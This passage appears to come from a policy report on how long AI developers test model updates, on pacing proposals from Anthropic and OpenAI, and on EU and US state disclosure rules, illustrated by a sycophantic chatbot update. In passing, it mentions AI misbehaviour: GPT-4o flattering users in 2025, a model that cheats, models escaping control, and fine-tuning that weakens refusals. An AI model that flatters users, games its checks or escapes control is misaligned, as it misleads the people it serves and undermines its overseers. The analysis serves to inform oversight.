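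The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. These moves may improve testing more than the six-week delay, which gives existing testers more time, because extra staff can also design tests that nobody had time to write before.

A later start to pre-training doesn't lengthen the testing of models Anthropic already has. The company can keep improving those models with post-training, new prompts and new tools, and did so when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while the next model was delayed. None of the voluntary steps Parekh describes sets a minimum testing time for an update. The steps address the danger of much more powerful models but leave in place most of the pressure to release ordinary updates quickly.

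A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Parekh cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released. Some want to reserve such models for internal use, and others want to stop training them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe.

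### What a lone delay costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Each day of delay costs Anthropic between $1.8 million and $18 million in revenue, according to the rough estimates in "How the cost of delay shortens testing". If its next model reaches customers six weeks late, the company loses between about $75 million and $750 million. That is a lot to spend on safety, but Anthropic can afford it, since even the higher figure is less than 5% of one quarter's revenue.

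The greater harm may be to Anthropic's position in research, because a later start could also delay the model's successors. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed the progress of its Gemini models to self-improvement. Anthropic's pause gave Google no reason to slow down and may have given it a better chance to take the lead.

Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. If shareholders reward caution, holding a model back is easier than the argument about incentives implies. But the price had dipped below that of the share sale the week before, so it might have recovered somewhat anyway. Tech Trenches reports that the index company MSCI was also adding the shares to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them.

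One company's example can change what its rivals do. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI made the same promise. This mechanism probably works best for practices that attract staff and cost little. A rival would lose customers by copying a six-week delay, but not by admitting an evaluator.

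### Why a shared rule changes the incentive

A developer that delays a release loses some business to its rivals. A rule that makes the rivals wait too prevents much of that loss. In the example in "How the cost of delay shortens testing", a developer that loses $4 million a day tests for nine days. If half of that loss comes from customers who go elsewhere, a shared rule cuts the cost to $2 million a day, and the developer tests for 16 days because that is now the best choice for its own finances. A developer that pledges to wait on its own still loses $4 million for each day of delay.

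A shared rule to wait also tempts companies to cheat, because one that secretly goes ahead while the others wait can win their customers. The rule therefore needs inspectors who can detect cheating and a penalty larger than the gain from it. Without them, a company can promise to wait if the others do, then abandon that promise by claiming that the others have already broken theirs.

Companies may also need the government's help to make such an agreement legal, since competitors who jointly delay their products risk breaking competition law. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had asked in July for the means to pace development, in a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

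Pacing here means controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with rules for American developers. That would remove the pressure they put on one another but not the pressure from China. Amodei thinks the best Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind American ones, and he would protect that lead with tighter export controls on advanced chips.

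### The rules Amodei proposes

Amodei wrote his first essay on pacing in September. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak models of 2023. By 2026 he believed that they could learn a great deal from current models and that AI was advancing much faster because it helped to build its successors. He therefore thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would be valuable if researchers used the time well.

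His November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block a release, internal use or further training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company and check its safety practices, much as bank supervisors do.
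- **A speed limit.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

Mandatory testing would help most with the problem described in "How much time testers get before a release", because a tester who can block a launch has more influence than one who depends on the developer's goodwill. But a law could require a test that nearly every model passes. Mowshowitz notes that the main developers already test their models and use outside testers, and he asks what would make the tests strict enough to matter.

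Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new federal law. He also wants states to be able to set stricter requirements. With both conditions in place, a company could not use a weak federal test as a defence against lawsuits or state requirements.

Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei offers little evidence for the last claim and doesn't say whether he would support a pause if every country joined it.

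### How much a waiting period slows development

The speed limit applies only to research, so a company could sell a new model on the first day of the waiting period. The limit is meant to give people time to study each generation of AI before it speeds up work on the next.

A simple model shows how much difference the length of the wait makes. Suppose researchers would need *D* days to build the next generation with older models, and the newest model lets them work *s* times as fast. If they have to wait *W* days before using it, the work takes

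*W* + (*D* − *W*) / *s*

days. The table shows the result when *D* is 180, an invented figure.

| Wait | Newest model doubles the speed | Newest model makes work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

If the newest model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day rule adds only a week. This may be close to the present situation, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The wait matters more as models get better at research. If the older models would need more than 90 days to produce a new generation, a 90-day wait means it takes at least 90 days, however fast the newest model works.

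The calculation also supports a criticism by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Even with the longest wait in the table, researchers finish in 135 days instead of 180. Amodei would answer that he wants to control the acceleration, not end it, and that a government agency could extend the wait if it had concerns about a model.

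The exemption for safety work is hard to police. A researcher who uses a new model to find out why an older one cheats may learn something that also makes the next one more capable. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides whether such research counts as safety work.

### OpenAI's parallel call

On the same day that Amodei's proposal appeared, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

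The company cites competition as its reason, saying shared standards are needed so that progress doesn't put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. It also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had ten equally likely options. To make their figures comparable, developers would have to test their models on the same texts and allow for differences in how the models divide text into pieces.

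Perplexity mainly reflects what a model learns in pre-training. Post-training can make a model better at using tools, or more willing to help with a crime, without improving its perplexity. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which it needs because a limit on perplexity alone would miss many of the updates that have gone wrong.

The proposal has no numerical thresholds, timetable or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches notes, so it would not yet bind anyone. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, which would at least let rivals see how fast it is moving. That could reassure them when OpenAI slows down and alarm them when it speeds up.

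### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether the November pause took place. Nobody else saw the original date for pre-training or will see it begin, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is complete. The company had also told investors about the delay before its share sale. Its 26 October prospectus listed a postponement of "more than a month" as a business risk, and in November the company presented the delay as an example of leadership.

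The prospectus is nevertheless good evidence that a delay occurred, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts this. The prospectus is weaker evidence of how long the delay lasted or why it happened, since a company might also postpone training because it lacks chips or its researchers aren't ready.

Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they saw the original schedule and the records of which projects used a new model. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. But the public version of the findings omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given evaluators all the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who sees the secrets but can't publish them can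 still confirm a date or a breach of the 14-day rule.

Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches sees a pattern of warnings about AI coming close to launches and fundraising, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned the dates. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any essay would appear near a launch.

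Anthropic delayed a model that was not yet earning anything and kept updating the ones that were, which limited how much it gave up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays", and the four months without a general release of Mythos probably did cost the company sales. The six weeks before pre-training will cost it sales only if the next model is late.

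### Who would gain from the rules

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve themselves, for instance by making it harder for others to compete. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging from long experience of corporate claims that Clark and Amodei believed what they said.

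Companies that sincerely worry about safety can still write rules that favour themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London also thinks the companies' fears about safety are real, but she calls the timing suspicious because the American companies began asking for a slower pace when cheap Chinese open models were undercutting them.

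Such rules could favour large firms, most clearly through fixed costs. If testing, evaluators and paperwork cost every frontier developer $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but 20% for a challenger with annual revenue of $500 million. A government could reduce the difference by paying for the tests from a levy on revenue.

Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not apply to most start-ups, which build products on other companies' models. The speed limit might even help challengers if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because the leader would have to wait while companies behind it caught up.

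Other critics expect the rules to be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could leave companies doing dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes their argument and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

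Anthropic's lobbying gives both groups of critics some support. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic was proposing. In October, *Politico* reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

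Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws. Amodei's November essay goes much further than the draft. He says promoting its five proposals will be one of his main priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws in practice. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

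## Which modifications the disclosure rules cover

Unless Congress passes a federal law like the one Amodei proposes, developers' legal duties to report on their tests will come mainly from the European Union and three American states. Lawmakers wrote these rules mostly with new models in mind, but they also had to decide which changes to an existing model require a report.

### How a label can avoid a report

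A duty to report on each new model gives developers a reason to describe a release as something else. Two launches in spring 2025, when system cards were voluntary, illustrate this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, saying the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available, although the public was already using it. Google published the card about three weeks after the release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

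Both explanations have some merit, since a card for a preview may be out of date by the final release, and a model no more capable than those already on sale adds little risk of misuse. But a preview can harm its users as much as a finished product, and a model behind the frontier can still flatter people or give them bad advice. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported civil society concerns that Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models broke its public commitments.

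Model names still affected what developers published in 2026. In August, AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, looked for the summaries of training data that EU law requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol from Luna, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Google published a single document for a family of models despite significant differences between them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often revealed important differences.

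### What the rules require

The table compares the main rules. As of December 2026, the European and Californian rules are in force, and the New York and Illinois rules are due to start on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers a report | When it is due | Who sees it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that follow its Code of Practice | A new model with systemic risk, or a change that undermines the case for its safety | By release; for a deliberate change, the developer must finish the report before release | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
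| EU AI Act, for companies that modify another company's model | A modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation | As above | As above | As above |
| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Before or at release | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Before or at release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
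| Illinois' SB 315 | The same | Before or at release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as much.

### How the EU treats updates

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part is its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. A developer that signs the Code writes a model report explaining why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable.

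The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. One example is a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or what it has access to. New post-training, extra tools or more computing power per answer could each cause such a change. The Code therefore covers several of the changes that Abraham and Bucknall place in the system layer, even though it formally applies to models, not whole products.

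If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before customers get the new version. It must then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can allow a developer acting in good faith another 15 business days if the developer sends an interim report without delay. These rules give testers more protection than California's law, which requires a report but largely lets the developer decide what to test.

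The public may see little of this, because developers have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

A developer can also avoid much of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause a systemic disaster.
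- The model scores no higher on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

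A model released since the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the standard for the comparison only if it has gone through the full process itself. A developer therefore can't compare each small update with the last one and let the differences add up unnoticed (see "Release methods that limit the harm from each change"). Models that were already on the market can serve as the standard without a full assessment, provided the developer has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable. This gives developers an easier start with older models such as GPT-4o.

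Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification has to take more than 10^25. Even extra post-training as large, relative to the original model, as Olmo 3.1's would fall well short of that threshold.

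The threshold exempts small firms from duties they could hardly carry out, but computation is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. Qi and colleagues, for example, weakened models' refusals with a single training pass through a small public dataset. The threshold doesn't exempt the original developer's own updates, because the Commission treats this later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, however little computation it uses.

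### What counts as "substantially modified"

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report.

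New York and Illinois adopted the same trigger for disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York also leaves it to large developers to describe which modifications they treat as meeting it.

This has some force, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the law also gives developers a reason to choose a narrow definition, since a broad one requires more reports, costs more and exposes them to more fines. A company that counts only updates that raise a model's scores on dangerous tasks can change the model's personality every week without reporting anything.

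California addressed part of the problem from spring 2025. A developer can no longer release a new frontier model and publish its card three weeks later. Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on the total computation used to train it, including later training, rather than on the developer's opinion. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and each update uses another 3 × 10^24. The fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

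Outsiders usually can't check this sum, because few developers publish their training computation. A capable model distilled from a larger one may also fall below the threshold, because it needs much less training of its own and the law doesn't expressly count the computation used for the larger model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

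Previews are harder to classify. Under California's rules, a developer deploys a model when it lets others use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company would struggle to claim this exception for a preview that it sells to the public. It might have a better case for an A/B test on 1% of its users. If so, it could test a version like HH before publishing anything about it.

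A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. But the law doesn't require the developer to disclose how many days anyone spent testing, so even a complete set of reports would not show whether testing periods are getting shorter.

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to add reporting requirements. The office could eventually ask for testing times without waiting for the legislature. Developers will also have 72 hours to tell the office about a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

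Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits every year, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties for audits and safety frameworks don't begin until January 2028. An auditor who could see every update might notice that a company never classifies one as substantial. A yearly audit comes too late to stop a bad update, but it might lead the company to classify later updates more honestly.

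The laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based. They generally don't cover companies that only build on other developers' models. Such companies are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So New York doesn't require a transparency report from a firm that connects someone else's model to its customers' bank accounts, even though doing so may create a serious new danger.

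### A change of personality

Suppose a large developer retrains its chatbot to sound warmer. The new version does no better on tests of maths, programming or dangerous knowledge, but it agrees with users too readily, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. The model exceeds the computation thresholds in both Europe and America.

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a report before release. Post-training has changed how the model tends to behave, which the Code gives as an example of a trigger, but the change must also undermine the developer's case that systemic risks are acceptable. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but its definition describes strategic attempts to distort people's beliefs or behaviour, which is a poor fit for a chatbot that praises bad business plans. Public mental health is on a longer list that developers consult for further risks. A hurried developer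 could reasonably argue that the update doesn't trigger a report, though a cautious one could decide that it does.

The developer also has to know what it has changed. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a developer without one would have no grounds to report the change before release. It would have to consider a report once it discovered the problem, but it might well have restored the old version by then.

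The Code's six-monthly updates on a developer's most capable models might not reveal the change either. The developer couldn't claim that nothing had changed, but it could still skip the report if a more capable model was due within a month or it judged the chatbot similarly safe. Because the benchmark scores are unchanged, that judgement would be easy to defend unless someone had measured the flattery.

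In California, whether a modification requires a report depends on the developer's own definition of a substantial modification. Even if the developer published a report, it might not mention flattery. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which excludes small harms spread across many separate conversations. The incident must also involve weapons that can kill many people, serious crimes by an AI acting on its own, or a model that escapes control.

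Developers in New York could also leave the update unreported, unless the new office adds requirements. Illinois uses the same trigger, so developers there could do the same, although auditors might later question that choice.

European officials are more likely to hear about the update after someone is hurt. Under the Code, a developer must report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or within 10 days if someone has died. California's definition of an incident is much narrower. It covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen weights or a model that escapes control, for example, but probably not a suicide after months of conversations with a sycophantic chatbot.

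If another company had fine-tuned the developer's model to make the chatbot warmer, it would almost certainly have used too little computation to take on a provider's duties in the EU. Under most of these rules, therefore, the kind of modification that did the most to show the danger of untested updates in 2025 could still be released to the public without a report.

### Approving changes in advance

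Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem, because makers of AI devices want to retrain them as new data come in. In the United States, a maker normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again.

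The plan describes each change and sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. The FDA expects the changes to be specific and few enough for the maker to test properly.

A company whose software looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays might want to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan might call for a test on 2,000 images that were not used in training. To pass, the retrained software would have to find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs and do no worse than before for any age group. The company could release the update as soon as it passed, but would have to apply for a new authorisation if it also wanted the software to look for tumours.

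The maker and the regulator agree on the pass mark before either knows the result, and usually before a launch date is close, so the maker can't decide afterwards that enthusiastic users outweigh a failed test. Because the tests are ready in advance, they delay an update less, which weakens the commercial reason to skip them.

Much of this could work for routine updates to a chatbot. A developer could file a plan for monthly post-training with fixed tests of refusals, sycophancy and behaviour in long conversations. The plan could limit how much worse the new version may do on any test, require a staged release, and specify what would trigger a rollback. For such updates, the developer would no longer have to decide each month whether a change was "substantial".

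General-purpose models, however, lack the X-ray software's single, well-defined purpose. Nobody can collect correct answers for everything people ask a chatbot the way doctors can collect X-rays with known diagnoses. The effects of training are also hard to confine to the change the developer intended. A plan to make a model better at following instructions would be little help if nobody expected the change to weaken its refusals, and a regulator might overlook sycophancy just as OpenAI did.

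Developers would also want broad plans. If a plan allowed any update that "improves helpfulness", it would cover almost everything, including the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Under a narrow plan, more updates would go to a regulator, which would need enough expert staff to review them quickly. Plans are better suited to frequent updates of a familiar kind. New tools and large gains in capability would fit poorly in any plan, because the developer can't specify the right tests before it knows what the model can do.

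The FDA's method also depends on its power to keep a device off the market. None of the state laws discussed here requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer could publish a change plan voluntarily, but under commercial pressure it could revise the plan as easily as it now revises its safety framework.

### Whether reporting changes what developers do

A reporting duty could lengthen testing if developers were ashamed to publish scant test results or feared a fine. But a single day's delay costs Anthropic more than California's maximum fine for one violation, by the rough estimates in "How the cost of delay shortens testing". A developer can also comply by publishing a report on launch day, without any extra testing.

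The EU's fines matter more. They depend on the previous year's revenue, which for Anthropic was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so the company could be fined up to about $138 million in 2026. If it could avoid a two-week assessment by breaking the rules, it would save about $25 million at the lower estimate of the cost of delay. The maximum fine would then deter it if the chance of having to pay was above about 18%. At the higher estimate, it would save about $250 million, so even the certainty of paying the maximum fine would not deter it.

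The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission can also demand access to models or order recalls. A recall would cost a developer far more than a two-week delay, so the power to order one may deter developers more than the fine does.

The record on training data suggests that enforcement changes what companies publish. The duty to summarise training data applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. In December 2025, the European think tank Open Future reported in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models. All three had signed the Code. Open Future suspected that each was stalling and waiting for someone else to publish first.

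By early August 2026, just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Companies had evidently written many of the 39 as the deadline approached. Many were not informative enough for readers to act on, and the lab gave most a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Developers named common datasets without saying which version they had used, for example, and none listed the websites it had crawled. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident.

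Public rankings can also influence what companies disclose, though the effect may not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. The average score had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the index's researchers began asking companies to submit reports. That year, companies released new information for an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the average score fell to about 40.

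The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and added companies, including xAI, which scored only 14, so the fall in scores exaggerates how much secrecy grew. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions, which it had reported a year earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by five, although the new indicators could account for part of each change.

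Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a good one. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, so a company can disclose much more if it or its customers care enough.

Companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The index also measures what companies disclose, not how well they test, so a developer could raise its score by describing a poor test in detail.

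None of these figures shows that a reporting duty has made anyone test an update for longer. Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had not formally assessed Claude Opus 4.6, but the disclosure did not make up for the missing assessment.

Reports can even reduce testing if the same people have to do both. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register that criticised a draft of the Code, warned that reporting every six months would divert safety staff to "redundant documentation". It called for updates only after major shifts in a model's risks. The final Code partly met this demand by allowing exceptions to the six-monthly reports. The submission's objections were not limited to paperwork, since it also opposed giving outside evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power on request.

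The time spent on reports matters most when few people are qualified to write them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer ships 50 updates a year and a full report takes specialists 15 working days. The reports would take 750 working days a year, which is more than three people's full-time work. A large company can afford to hire three more people, but if only a dozen of its staff can design good tests for dangerous behaviour, moving three of them to reports would weaken its testing. Automated results and a standard form would greatly reduce the time most reports take.

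The EU's AI Office also has to read these documents. When the Code appeared, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They described the AI Office's staff as few and under constant pressure from urgent deadlines. If developers sent the office a long document every time they changed a model's tone, officials might miss a document about a more important change.

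### Matching the duty to the change

The Future Society would make the duty proportional to the change. Its paper *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms. Its examples include letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet write longer answers and adding web search to Mistral's chatbot. Minor improvements and changes to tools for software developers would get a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage updates that improve safety.

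The proposal would direct effort to many of the modifications that most need it. Adding a tool that lets a model act on the internet, for example, deserves more scrutiny than correcting a product name. The proposal would also help businesses that build on other companies' models. The Future Society imagines a start-up whose mental health assistant begins to echo patients' wishes after a routine update to its underlying model. The start-up would be better prepared if the developer had told it what had changed and how.

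Deciding which group an update belongs to is difficult. OpenAI could have described the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as a minor improvement in personality, and the proposal might then have exempted it. The Future Society recognises that defining and measuring changes is the hard part and calls for clear thresholds. Thresholds based on capability would still miss changes in behaviour, so a safer version of the proposal would use the results of automated behavioural tests, as well as the description of the update, to decide whether a fuller assessment was necessary.

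The Future Society also wants standardised public documentation for all changes to models, and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time. For a small update, a short form could be enough, listing what the developer changed, which tests it ran on the released version, how the results differed from the previous version's, and how many days the testers had. Adding the number of days would take almost no effort. After a few hundred updates, researchers could begin to compare hurried ones with those that testers had longer to examine.
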